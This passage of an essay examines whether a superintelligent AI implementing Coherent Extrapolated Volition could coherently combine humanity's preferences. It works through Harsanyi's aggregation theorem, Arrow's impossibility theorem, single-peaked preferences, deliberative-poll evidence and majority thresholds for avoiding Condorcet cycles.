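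The proof shows that w and v add up to 1, because two bananas are worth 1, but it doesn't otherwise fix them. It also assumes that the AI can give Ann and Bob different fruit, but everybody has to share one future. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the theorem holds without this assumption, though the mathematics is harder and more than one set of weights may then fit.

Harsanyi's indifference condition does not guarantee that the weights are positive. Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* gives two conditions that restrict their signs. If the AI must find one lottery at least as good as another whenever everybody does, nobody's weight needs to be negative. If it must also prefer a lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one, all the weights can be positive.

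A commenter on Mennen's post tried for some time to find a counterexample, and one of the attempts shows how much the lotteries contribute:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Charlie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposed AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Among the four outcomes, the only strict preference that all three people share is for Z over W, and the proposed AI shares it. Mennen replied that the second axiom also covers gambles. All three people prefer an even chance of X or Y to W, but the AI is indifferent because it values X, Y and W at 0. The AI's utility for each outcome is Alice's plus Bob's minus Charlie's, a weighted sum in which Charlie's utility has a negative weight. The commenter eventually accepted that the axioms imply the result.

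### Equality and fair lotteries

The two coin tosses also illustrate an egalitarian objection to Harsanyi's condition, which requires the AI to be indifferent between them. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the first, which produces either two good results or two bad ones, because the second always leaves one person with a coconut while the other gets something better.

Mennen thought that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, and that their utility functions already reflect this. If Ann and Bob each have a utility equal to the square root of their coins, the sum of their utilities is higher if they split 100 coins evenly (14.1) than if Ann gets them all (10). He warned that adding a further term for equality could lead the AI to do something that everybody opposes. The coin tosses are an example. An AI that preferred the first toss would still choose it if doing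 so made the apples and strawberries slightly smaller, although both Ann and Bob would then prefer the second.

Another commenter pointed out that fairness can call for a lottery. If six people want one indivisible slice of pie, the fair procedure is to roll a die, but a VNM-rational AI can't prefer the roll to every one of its possible outcomes, because it values a lottery at the average value of those outcomes. If five people value the slice at 1 and the sixth at 1.1, the roll is worth about 1.02 in total, so an AI that adds utilities with equal weights gives the slice to the sixth person without rolling. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, credit the economist Peter Diamond with extending egalitarian objections to choices under risk in 1967.

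In Wei Dai's higher-stakes version, one agent gets utility 1 if 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another has the same utility function for staples. Without an AI they would fight, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that makes neither worse off than fighting would must prefer a coin toss, which gives each a 50 per cent chance, to certain paperclips or certain staples, and no VNM-rational agent has that preference.

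One commenter rejected the requirement that nobody be worse off because it would protect a kidnapper's interest in keeping his captive. Dai answered that ordinary fairness, or bargaining, can create the same problem. He also said that people with the power to shut the project down will want to know that they won't lose by it.

Yudkowsky suggested letting the AI's utility function depend on a coin toss. Each agent has an even chance of winning, and the winner gets an AI that is VNM-rational from then on. Dai accepted that this works technically but found it unsatisfying, because the two agents have already picked the lottery themselves and the resulting AI does not embody their joint preferences.

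He is right about the AI, but CEV's initial dynamic makes a single first decision, which could include a lottery without the AI having to prefer lotteries afterwards. With equal weights, paperclips and staples also have the same total, so the AI could toss a coin to break the tie without violating any axiom. The conflict with VNM rationality arises when the totals differ and people still want the toss.

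### Would an AI that favours the worst off do better?

The commenter with the pie concluded that the AI might not be VNM-rational, which did not seem "inherently horrible". A reply proposed dropping that requirement and strengthening unanimity to compensate. The stronger condition is that, for every possible guess about which choices the AI will face, there should be no other method of choosing that everybody expects to be better for them.

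Maximin, the rule that favours the option whose worst-off person does best, fails this test. The example has two people, x and y:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| y | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The AI will have to choose either between A and B or between B and C, with even odds. If it follows maximin, it picks B in both cases, and x and y each get 1. If it maximizes the sum of their utilities, it picks A in the first case and C in the second. Both x and y would prefer that it maximize the sum, because each then expects half of 4, or 2, instead of 1.

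The result depends on how little x and y know. If the choice between A and B has probability q, the sum gives x an expected 4(1 − q) and y an expected 4q, so both prefer it to maximin only when q lies between a quarter and three quarters. At q = 0.9, x expects 0.4 and prefers maximin. Requiring a method to pass the test for every guess is demanding, but nobody today knows which futures a superintelligence could bring about, so living people are in roughly the position of x and y.

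A maximin AI could also avoid the loss by settling its policy in advance, since the plan "A in the first case, C in the second" gives both people 2 and is the best available for the worst off. But once it faced the choice between A and B, it would want to abandon the plan, because A gives x 0 and B gives x 1. An AI that adds utilities would have no such reason to abandon its plan.

### Why this does not contradict Arrow

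Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Arrow's, though it seems to provide what Arrow proved impossible, a complete and transitive collective preference that respects unanimity and has no dictator. Arrow looks for a rule that covers every profile, and IIA restricts how the rule's results for different profiles can differ. Harsanyi takes one profile as given and asks which collective preferences fit it, so IIA doesn't apply. If Ann changes her mind, the theorem applies afresh to the new profile, and the new weights can be unrelated to the old ones. Relative utilitarianism, for example, produces a weighted sum for every profile, as Harsanyi requires, but it breaks IIA because the weights depend on each person's best and worst options.

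Sen objected that utilitarianism can't rest on weights that can change with people's preferences. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered with a version that covers many profiles. The rule takes any VNM utility functions people might have and returns a collective preference that must also satisfy the VNM axioms. Mongin keeps Harsanyi's indifference condition and adds the weaker version of IIA that Sen used. Given a rich enough set of lotteries, the same weights must then apply to every profile. If swapping people's utility functions must also leave the result unchanged, the weights are equal.

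Harsanyi's rule escapes Arrow's theorem because it treats utility numbers as comparable between people. Mongin shows that once the collective preference depends only on people's utility numbers, requiring it to obey the VNM independence axiom is equivalent to assuming comparable units. He also proves that if the rule must ignore each person's choice of zero point and unit, one person's preferences must decide the result, as in Sen's theorem. With fixed weights, rescaling Ann's numbers could reverse a close result unless only one person has any weight.

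CEV's designers therefore cannot use Harsanyi's theorem to avoid the earlier difficulties. They can use the same weights for all profiles, which assumes a common scale, or let the weights vary with what people want, which violates IIA.

### When people disagree about the odds

The theorem assumes that everybody accepts the same probabilities. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob disagree about whether a project will lead to future X or future Y. X is worth 10 to Ann and −12 to Bob, Y is worth −12 to Ann and 10 to Bob, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both. Ann is 95 per cent sure of X and Bob is 95 per cent sure of Y, so each expects a gain of 8.9 and favours the project. But the total is −2 in either future, so an AI that gave them equal weight would overrule their unanimous preference and reject the project, whatever probabilities it assigned to X and Y.

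Mongin and Pivato explain that this problem is general. Society can respect people's unanimous preferences both before and after the uncertainty resolves if people agree on the probabilities, but these two requirements conflict when their beliefs differ. Mongin and Pivato emphasize this problem more than Sen's objections because most economists think people's beliefs normally differ.

When a commenter raised this literature, Mennen replied that it hardly matters for a friendly AI. The AI would have better estimates than anybody else, and the second axiom could refer to what people would want if they knew the odds as well as the AI does. In the example, at least one of Ann and Bob is badly wrong, and either might drop the project after learning more. This answer works better for CEV than it would for a parliament, because CEV already asks what people would want if they knew more. The commenter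 then noted that the answer is incomplete if people start from different prior beliefs that no amount of shared evidence would reconcile.

### Is it only a way of writing preferences down?

Harsanyi believed his theorem gave utilitarianism a new foundation. Sen accepted the mathematics but called the theorem "primarily a representation theorem". He argued that utilitarians add up welfare, but VNM utilities describe choices among lotteries, and the theorem doesn't connect the two. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015) quotes Sen's "representation theorem" passage and tries to answer it.

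The economist John Weymark added that even the sum depends partly on which numbers we use to represent preferences. The VNM axioms concern which lottery someone prefers, and other numbers can represent the same preferences. Suppose Ann's utility for an outcome is 2, Bob's is 3, and an AI that weights them equally gives the outcome 5. If we replace every utility u with 2 to the power of u, Ann's becomes 4, Bob's becomes 8, and the AI's becomes 32. Every ranking stays the same, but the AI's utility is now the product of Ann's and Bob's instead of the sum.

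Fleurbaey and Mongin respond by imagining an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare and has never considered risk. They assume that this person's ranking could be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies the VNM axioms and Harsanyi's indifference condition. From this and some technical conditions, they prove that everybody's welfare numbers are VNM utilities, apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

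To see why, suppose everybody's VNM utility were the square root of their welfare. The utilitarian is indifferent between 50 units of welfare each for Ann and Bob, 100 for Ann and none for Bob, and the reverse. By Harsanyi's theorem, some weighted sum of the square roots must also rate the three outcomes equally. The two unequal outcomes get the same score only if the weights are equal, but with weights of 1, the even split scores 14.1 and the other two score 10. A weighted sum of utilities can always match the utilitarian's ranking only if utility increases linearly with welfare. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then maximize a weighted sum of welfare.

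This is a good answer to the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but only if a utilitarian would accept both conditions under risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin also concede that the weights may be unequal, which no classical utilitarian would accept. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that without an assumption of this kind, the theorem leaves open whether to give priority to the worse off. If everybody's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with 5 units each score 4.5 in total, while a pair with 10 and 0 scores 3.2. The AI then gives priority to the worse off, and the theorem ties this priority to individuals' caution about gambling with their own well-being.

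Sen's objection is less of a problem for CEV than for Harsanyi's larger ambition, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to carry out people's wishes, not to maximize their welfare, and VNM utilities do at least describe wishes. But if these utilities don't measure welfare, there is less reason to count one unit of Ann's utility the same as one unit of Bob's.

### Whose gains count for how much?

Harsanyi's theorem shows what form a consistent rule must take but doesn't determine the weights. Any set of positive weights gives a consistent rule. An AI that weights Ann at 0.99 and Bob at 0.01 satisfies every axiom, and so does one that copies Ann's utility function and ignores Bob's. When a commenter pointed this out, Mennen agreed that the theorem's conclusion is too weak to rule out every bad way of combining preferences.

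He used the same freedom to answer the worry about utility monsters, since the AI can give a monster's utilities a tiny weight. That works, but somebody has to decide who counts as a monster and how small the weight should be.

One of Mennen's own examples shows a problem with giving everyone's utility function equal weight. An egoist cares only about his own happiness, e. An altruist cares about the average of the egoist's happiness and her own, (e + a)/2. Their utilities add up to 1.5e + 0.5a, so the egoist's happiness counts three times as much as the altruist's. To count their happiness equally, the AI has to give the egoist's utility function no weight. People who had "grown up farther together" might well care more about one another, and an AI that added their utilities equally would then favor whoever had changed least.

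Combining people's values also requires deciding whose values to include. Mennen's default was to include everybody alive when the AI takes over. A commenter said this would encourage people to produce others who share their values. A reply added that it would also encourage them to kill people who don't, and Mennen then tentatively suggested an earlier cut-off date.

Harsanyi argued for equal weights in another theorem, which Mongin and Pivato also discuss. An impartial observer judges futures while imagining an equal chance of being each person, with that person's preferences. The result is the average of everyone's utilities. But the observer has to compare being Ann in some future with being Bob in it, and it is doubtful that anyone can fully adopt another person's preferences. The observer also brings a personal attitude to risk, so two equally impartial observers may arrive at different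 sums.

Yudkowsky also noted this gap in the March 2013 thread. He took theorems by Stuart Armstrong to show that it is very hard to avoid wasting possible gains for everybody without adding utilities in some sense, "with the big issue being the choice of scaling factor".

People might settle the weights by bargaining instead of choosing them directly. A commenter on Mennen's post asked about parliamentary models, in which delegates for different views negotiate and vote. Another replied that if the parliament never passes up an option that is better for some delegates and worse for none, its choice maximizes some weighted sum, at least when no coin tosses are involved. The reply added that the parliament need not reach that choice by adding up values. The bargaining rules would then determine the weights, and the programmers who wrote the rules might not know whom they had favoured.

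## Would better-informed people agree enough for the theorem not to matter?

Weights and scales matter only to the extent that people still disagree after the AI has extrapolated their wishes. Yudkowsky hoped that much of the disagreement would be gone by then. If so, the programmers might not mind that their rule breaks one of Arrow's conditions, because the problem would arise only for sets of wishes that humanity doesn't have. This reply amounts to rejecting unrestricted domain, Arrow's condition that a rule must work for every possible set of preferences.

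### A rule that fails somewhere

Arrow proved that every rule breaks at least one of his conditions somewhere among all the possible profiles, but not necessarily on the profile that humanity would present. If nobody is indifferent and the number of people is odd, pairwise majority voting fails only on profiles that produce a Condorcet cycle.

The programmers could therefore use majority voting and add a fallback for cycles, such as summing everyone's normalized utilities. The combined rule would cover every profile, so by Arrow's theorem it would still violate one of the theorem's conditions, in this case IIA. But if extrapolated humanity had no cycle, the AI would never use the fallback. This partly answers Arrow's own argument for unrestricted domain, that a group must choose its rule before it knows what its members want.

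Moreover, only some failures can show up on a single profile. These include a cycle and a collective ranking that overrides a unanimous preference, but a breach of IIA shows up only when two profiles are compared.

### How much agreement is enough

Majority voting can avoid cycles even when people's rankings differ a lot. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that it does so whenever preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in one line, the same for everyone, so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction.

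Suppose the question is how much a superintelligence should do for people. Under A it does nothing, under B it helps only in emergencies, under C it also cures diseases, and under D it also runs the economy. Five people rank these options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | A | B | C | D |
| Bob | B | A | C | D |
| Cat | C | B | D | A |
| Dan | C | D | B | A |
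| Eve | D | C | B | A |

No two of them give the same ranking, and only Cat and Dan share a favourite. Yet C beats A and B by 3 to 2 each, and beats D by 4 to 1. B beats A by 4 to 1 and D by 3 to 2. D beats A by 3 to 2. The collective ranking is C, B, D, A, with no cycle.

In Black's argument, we arrange the five people by their favourites from left to right, and the middle person's favourite is C. That person and everyone further right prefer C to anything on its left, so C has at least three of the five votes against any of those options. By the same reasoning, C has at least three votes against anything on its right, so it must win every vote.

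Arrow's proof does not work when everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. The proof uses Condorcet's three rankings, in which each of three options comes last in somebody's list. With single-peaked preferences, nobody ranks the middle one of the three last. Arrow pointed out that majority voting meets all his other conditions if the rule only has to handle single-peaked profiles and an odd number of people.

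Amartya Sen found a weaker requirement in 1966, which he called value restriction. For any three options, it is enough that everyone agrees that a particular one isn't the best, or isn't the worst, or isn't in the middle. An AI that merged all minds into one might meet the last condition, if some people ranked it above both alternatives and everyone else ranked it below both. People can therefore disagree bitterly about such a proposal and still have majority preferences that don't cycle. Sen's result also requires an odd number of people with an opinion, since ties can make majority preferences intransitive, but this hardly matters with billions of voters.

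The result can also hold when a few people don't fit the pattern. If 90 people out of 100 have single-peaked preferences along one line, and every majority among them is at least 11 votes wide, the other ten cannot reverse any of those majorities. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) measure how close a group comes to Black's condition by the largest share of its members whose preferences are single-peaked along the same line. They generated a million random preference profiles with three options and found that one option was more likely to beat or tie with all the others when this share was larger.

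Their measure needs some care when there are few options, because the share of people whose rankings fit a single line is then never very low. With three options, a line allows four of the six possible rankings, and if no one ranks any options as tied, some line always fits at least two thirds of the people. Even Condorcet's three voters reach two thirds. The minimum falls to one third with four options and to two fifteenths with five.

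### More than one issue

Black's result depends on the options lying on a single line. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat must settle two issues, each on a scale from 0 to 6: how much of the universe to leave untouched, and how much the AI should help in daily life. Ann wants 0 on both. Bob wants 6 on the first and 0 on the second, and Cat wants the reverse. Each prefers whichever proposal is closer to their ideal. The table shows how far each of three proposals is from each person's ideal.

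| | X (0 and 2) | Y (4 and 0) | Z (2 and 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Bob | 6.3 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Cat | 4.0 | 7.2 | 2.8 |

Ann and Cat prefer X to Y, Ann and Bob prefer Y to Z, and Bob and Cat prefer Z to X. The majorities form a cycle, although all three people have a simple and reasonable view of each issue.

They could vote on each issue separately. Two of the three want 0 on the first issue and two want 0 on the second, so the result would be 0 on both, which is Ann's ideal. But Bob and Cat would both prefer 3 on each issue.

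The political scientist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that majority votes on two or more issues rarely have a stable winner. A proposal is generally unbeatable only if each person who wants to move it in one direction is matched by another who wants to move it in exactly the opposite direction. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that without this balance, a chain of majority votes can usually lead from any proposal to any other, including proposals that everybody dislikes.

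An AI implementing CEV would not have to let people vote in such a chain. But Plott's and McKelvey's results mean that it could face cycles even if people had moderate, sensible views on each issue. The question of what arrangement humanity wants next surely involves more than one issue. It could still have a clear answer if people agreed on which issue mattered most and ranked the futures along that one.

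### Random people are a poor guide

How likely is a cycle if people do not agree on a line? The usual calculation assumes that every ranking is equally likely for every person. With three options and a very large number of people, the mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud found in 1952 that the chance of a cycle is

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3),

or about 8.8 per cent. Richard Niemi and Herbert Weisberg published figures for longer lists in 1968. The chance that no option beats all the others is about 17.5 per cent with four options, 25 per cent with five and 49 per cent with ten. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a paper about training language models on people's preferences, gives a lower bound for random preferences. With n options, the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. So it approaches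 certainty as the list grows, and a superintelligence would have a very long list.

These numbers, which look bad for CEV, depend on the odd assumption that people choose their rankings at random. If eight billion people did so, every vote would be nearly a tie, with the winner typically leading by about 90,000 votes, or one vote for every 90,000 people. If one person in a thousand instead ranked the options A, B, C and everyone else still chose at random, those eight million people would give A a lead over B and C, and B a lead over C. These leads would be far too large for chance to overturn, so a cycle would be practically impossible.

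A small bias can also make a cycle practically certain. If the eight million are split evenly among Condorcet's three rankings, each majority in the cycle leads by about 2.7 million votes. Ilia Tsetlin, Michel Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman argued in 2003 that departing from equal odds makes cycles less likely in very large groups, unless the population leans towards a cycle. The effect on CEV therefore depends on which way extrapolated people lean.

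One way to model ignorance of how people would rank three options is to treat every division of humanity among the six possible rankings as equally likely. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, about 6 per cent of these divisions produce a cycle. This is a better model than assigning each person a ranking at random, but it still leaves out the reasons people have for their views. List and colleagues cite several authors who argue that cycles are rare in real life, but add that this is not fully accepted in the literature. One real example is a cycle among Danish voters over who should be prime minister, which the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported in 2001.

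### An impossibility theorem for one profile

Some economists made a similar reply to Arrow in the 1950s and 1960s. They held that a society needs a ranking only for the preferences its members actually have, not for others they might have had. In 1976, Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, answered with impossibility theorems that involve only a single profile of preferences.

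Since IIA compares different profiles, they replaced it with a condition that compares different pairs of options. If each person ranks A against B the same way they rank C against D, the collective ranking must treat the two pairs alike. They also assumed that people's preferences are varied enough. In the strongest version of this assumption, for every combination of rankings that people could give three options, the list contains three options that they rank that way. With these two conditions and the Pareto condition, any complete and transitive collective ranking follows one person's strict preferences throughout.

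The proof resembles Arrow's, but it keeps one profile fixed and picks different options from the list where Arrow's moves to a new profile. To split a decisive group in two, it uses three options that the two parts and everyone else rank in Condorcet's pattern. The variety condition guarantees that such options exist. One part of the group must win on some pair, and the new condition extends this result to every other pair on which opinion divides the same way.

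Single-peaked preferences block this proof too, because the list then contains no three options in Condorcet's pattern. In the earlier example, the five people's collective ranking happens to match Cat's, but she hasn't overruled anybody, because a majority always agrees with her. A dictator is more troubling when preferences are varied, because one person then gets their way against everybody else on some options.

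Would convergence remove the variety? If people ended up with identical rankings, it would. Partial agreement may achieve surprisingly little. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat agree on every public question, but each would still like a larger share of six spare galaxies:

| | Ann | Bob | Cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ann ranks these divisions X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cat ranks them Z, X, Y, which produces Condorcet's cycle again. More generally, if each person cares even slightly about something private, and the AI can vary these private things independently, then for any pattern of rankings it can construct three futures that people would rank that way. People would have to converge on how to share things as well as on everything else. If all three came to prefer giving everybody two galaxies and were indifferent among X, Y and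 Z, the cycle would disappear.

One reason to doubt that better-informed people would agree enough is that long reflection may strip away the egalitarian values their culture taught them, as Mitchell_Porter suggested in a comment on lukeprog's post. He concluded that an egalitarian result would have to come from a democratic culture, or simply from the personal morality of the people running CEV.

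The weak point of the single-profile theorems is their condition that if people divide the same way over two pairs of options, the collective ranking must treat both pairs the same way. Paul Samuelson attacked it in 1977 with an example about chocolates. Suppose Ann has 100, Bob has none, and both want as many as possible. Most people would think it better if Ann gave Bob one. But Bob would also favour every later transfer, and Ann would oppose it. If the collective ranking approves the first transfer, the condition therefore requires it to approve the rest, until Bob has all 100.

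The condition is unreasonable here because it ignores how much each person already has and how much they would gain or lose. It is even less reasonable for CEV, since Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider how strong people's wishes are. So the theorems are a good answer to the claim that having only one profile is enough to escape Arrow, but a poor argument against an AI that can compare Ann's loss with Bob's gain.

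### What a weekend of discussion does

Nobody can observe extrapolated people, but political scientists have observed what happens when ordinary people learn more about an issue and discuss it. *Deliberative Distortions*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, describes the hope that discussion brings people closer to their "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Those conditions are very close to two of Yudkowsky's clauses, knowing more and thinking faster.

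List and colleagues used data from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups, with moderators who don't push them towards or away from consensus, and question experts with opposing views. They then answer the original questions again. The nine polls covered 13 issues and had between 132 and 343 participants each. On each issue, people ranked three to five options, and List and colleagues calculated the share whose rankings fitted the best common line before and after the weekend.

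| Issue | Options | Lowest possible share without ties | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing property tax between towns, New Haven | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| Electricity policy, one Texas utility (HL&P) | 4 | 33% | 52% | 68% |
| Electricity goals, another Texas utility (WTU) | 5 | 13% | 24% | 33% |
| Australia's head of state | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
| Changes to the British monarchy | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

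The share rose by an average of ten percentage points across all 13 issues. It rose 14 points on the seven issues that had received the least public attention and barely changed on the three best-known ones. Nine of the 13 increases were statistically significant by a rough test. The share rose about 15 points among participants who knew more at the end, compared with 5 among the rest, which suggests that learning played a part.

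On nine of the 13 issues, first choices were more scattered after the weekend than before it, but participants seem to have agreed more about what they were disagreeing about. In a discussion of energy, for example, people may learn that coal is cheap and dirty, that gas is cleaner but more expensive, and that wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They can then rank the three by how much they would pay for clean air. Even if they never agree on how much to pay, their preferences become single-peaked, which is all Black's theorem needs to rule out cycles.

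There is some evidence that the discussions themselves caused the change. In New Haven, half the participants discussed taxes first and the local airport second, and the other half did the reverse. Each half's preferences about taxes came closer to a line mostly during the part of the weekend when it discussed taxes.

Still, the study shows less than CEV would need. On all 13 issues, some option beat or tied with all the others both before and after the weekend, so discussion removed no cycles at the top of the ranking. With five options, only about a third of the participants fitted the best line even at the end. List and colleagues expect the share of people who fit one line to approach 100 per cent as deliberation increases, but the three best-known issues started only about a quarter of the way from the lowest possible share to complete single-peakedness, after a lot of public argument.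 The AI would have far more than a weekend, but also far more than five options to deal with.

Researchers do not seem to have repeated this measurement on new deliberative polls. The closest later field study, *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023), examined 19 forums, including a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. It measured how closely differences in people's reasons matched differences in the policies they preferred. The match improved in the great majority of forums, and improved most where the organizers had first spent time building the group. The result fits the idea that discussion gives people a shared picture of the problem, but the study did not test for single-peaked preferences or cycles.

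The other follow-ups are simulations, with mixed results. Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that rational discussion usually brought simulated people's preferences closer to an orderly pattern that also allows for indifference. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create irrational group preferences. Sahrani's master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (2025), replicated some of their results and built a model in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of people they trust, calibrated on a large deliberative experiment called America in One Room. Cycles became rarer when the simulated people also discussed where the candidates stood on each issue. The model fitted the data better when trust depended on ego than when it depended on knowledge.

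That last finding matters for the clause about having "grown up farther together", because a faithful simulation of that process might give confident people more influence than well-informed ones. Luskin and colleagues also list claims that group discussion makes attitudes more alike, pushes them towards an extreme or lets some participants dominate. Any of these effects could look like convergence from outside, so the programmers would have to decide which kinds of influence the AI should include.

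### What Yudkowsky and his readers expected

Yudkowsky argued that when people's wishes are combined, hatreds would cancel out and love for everyone would be reinforced. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but each side's hatred is offset by the other's. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes strengthen each other.

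Goodwill doesn't rule out cycles, though the comparison with a laser is attractive. Three people who love everyone equally might still rank freedom, safety and happiness for humanity in Condorcet's pattern. Better information, which Yudkowsky expected to remove many conflicts, can also divide people who used to agree. If Ann wants to ban a drug because she thinks it is dangerous, and Bob wants to ban it because he thinks intoxication is wrong, learning that it is safe ends their agreement.

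Yudkowsky wrote that he would welcome a chain of moral logic that any open-minded person must follow, since CEV would find it, but he thought it "quite unlikely" that such a grand unifying theory existed and did not rely on one. Black's result shows that people can hold different moral theories and still have coherent majority preferences.

If a first extrapolation did not produce agreement, Yudkowsky would let the AI try again with people extrapolated further, and perhaps with the steps in another order. He wanted it to try only a few variations, and he wanted a human "Last Judge" to check the answer. An AI that searches for a version of growing up together that makes people agree may choose one in which they agree because they have become conformists, a risk he did not discuss.

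His readers were less hopeful that people would agree on values than on facts, as in the scenario that opens lukeprog's 2011 post. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström went further and doubted that human values can be made coherent at all. If he is right about individuals too, the AI would have trouble working out each person's ranking, even before it tried to combine them.

The reply is logically sound, since a rule that fails only on preference profiles humanity does not have would do no harm. But it is unproven that better-informed people would avoid those profiles. The polls make it plausible that they would disagree in a more orderly way on questions with a handful of options and one main trade-off. An AI that had already extrapolated everyone's volition could check for cycles directly, but its programmers would have to decide in advance what it should do if it found any.

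## Can the AI act only where people's wishes agree?

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so if it found a Condorcet cycle, it could leave that question alone. Arrow's conditions do not allow this, because they require a collective ranking of every pair of options. But Yudkowsky did not ask for a ranking of all possible futures, so one reply to the objection is that Arrow's theorem rules out something CEV does not need.

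### The rules for coherence and influence

Yudkowsky's 2004 text treats coherence as a matter of degree. It increases as more people want the same thing, and as they want it with stronger feeling or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people object, though muddled objections count for less. In his example, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel out a minor, muddled preference the other way held by 60 per cent. He also thought that blocking agreement should be easier than creating it.

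Yudkowsky uses "influence" for what the AI does based on this agreement. The AI needs much less consensus to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Warnings from our distant future selves also count for more than their instructions. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that those selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not made yet, the AI should keep the options open. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

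Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a simple one behaves roughly this way if the strengths of different people's preferences share a common scale. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer A to B by 1 unit each, 10 prefer B to A by 4 units each, and 30 don't care. Plain addition favours A by 60 to 40. But if the AI counts opposition double, it prefers one future to another only when the gains are more than twice the losses. It then prefers neither A, because 60 is less than 80, nor B, because 40 is less than 120, so it reaches no verdict and both options stay open.

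This formula cannot produce a cycle. Suppose the AI prefers A to B and B to C. Each person's score for moving directly from C to A is at least as high as their combined score for moving from C to B and then from B to A. Someone who gains at both steps, or loses at both, has the same score either way. Someone who gains 3 at one step and loses 2 at the other scores 3 − 4 = −1 over the two steps but +1 for the direct move, because the gain and the loss offset each other before any loss is doubled. The AI must therefore also prefer A to C.

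Designers who had a common scale for people's utilities could get around the theorem by adding those utilities up. They would not need to count opposition double, though doing so would make the AI more cautious.

### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Yudkowsky took back most of these rules a few pages later but left the earlier passage in to show that he was still working on them. He decided that he had been confusing two purposes for CEV, which could be a way of asking humanity what it wants next or a pleasant place to live for a while. The rules for coherence and influence now belonged mainly to the second purpose, which he did not want the programmers to build in.

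Yudkowsky worried that requiring broad agreement for any change would create inertia. Humanity might get stuck with the programmers' first design, because people would need broad agreement even to relax the requirement. He wanted people to compromise when they write rules, but not when they decide how to make rules. A "sufficiently strong win" might therefore have to be enough to rewrite the whole system. He would keep the earlier rules in the first stage only if they did not create this inertia.

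He did not say how strong a win would be enough, and the theorem makes the threshold hard to choose. A low threshold allows Condorcet's cycles to recur, while a high one again often prevents the AI from acting.

### How many people are "most"?

Arbital's later version of CEV asks for what "most existing humans" would want, and advises the AI to ignore matters on which their wishes don't cohere. If people agree that they don't want a paperclip-making machine to eat them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. If their wishes cohere nowhere, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of extrapolation and should rethink it. Arbital warns against trying a dozen definitions, because the one the programmers finally accepted would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

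If "most" means more than half, the AI could face an impossible task. Suppose it has the resources for only two of three projects: restoring the forests, ending disease and settling other stars. Ann wants the forests and the cures, Bob wants the cures and the stars, and Cat wants the stars and the forests. Two of the three people support each project, but the AI cannot carry out all three, even though it could fulfill any one person's wishes.

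A higher threshold solves this. Suppose each of m projects has the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the population. Fewer than 1/m of the people then oppose any one project, so the opponents of all m projects together make up less than the whole population. At least one person therefore supports all m projects. Since each person's wishes can be achieved together, the AI can carry out all the projects.

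The same counting works for cycles. In a cycle of m options, nobody with a transitive ranking can agree with all m steps, because their own preferences would then be circular. Each person agrees with at most m − 1 steps, so the average support for a step is at most (m − 1)/m, and the steps cannot all have more than that. Condorcet's three voters reach exactly two thirds on each step. To rule out every cycle, the AI must therefore require more than this share before it ranks one option above another:

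| Number of options | Share the AI must require |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | more than 66.7% |
| 4 | more than 75% |
| 10 | more than 90% |
| 100 | more than 99% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% |

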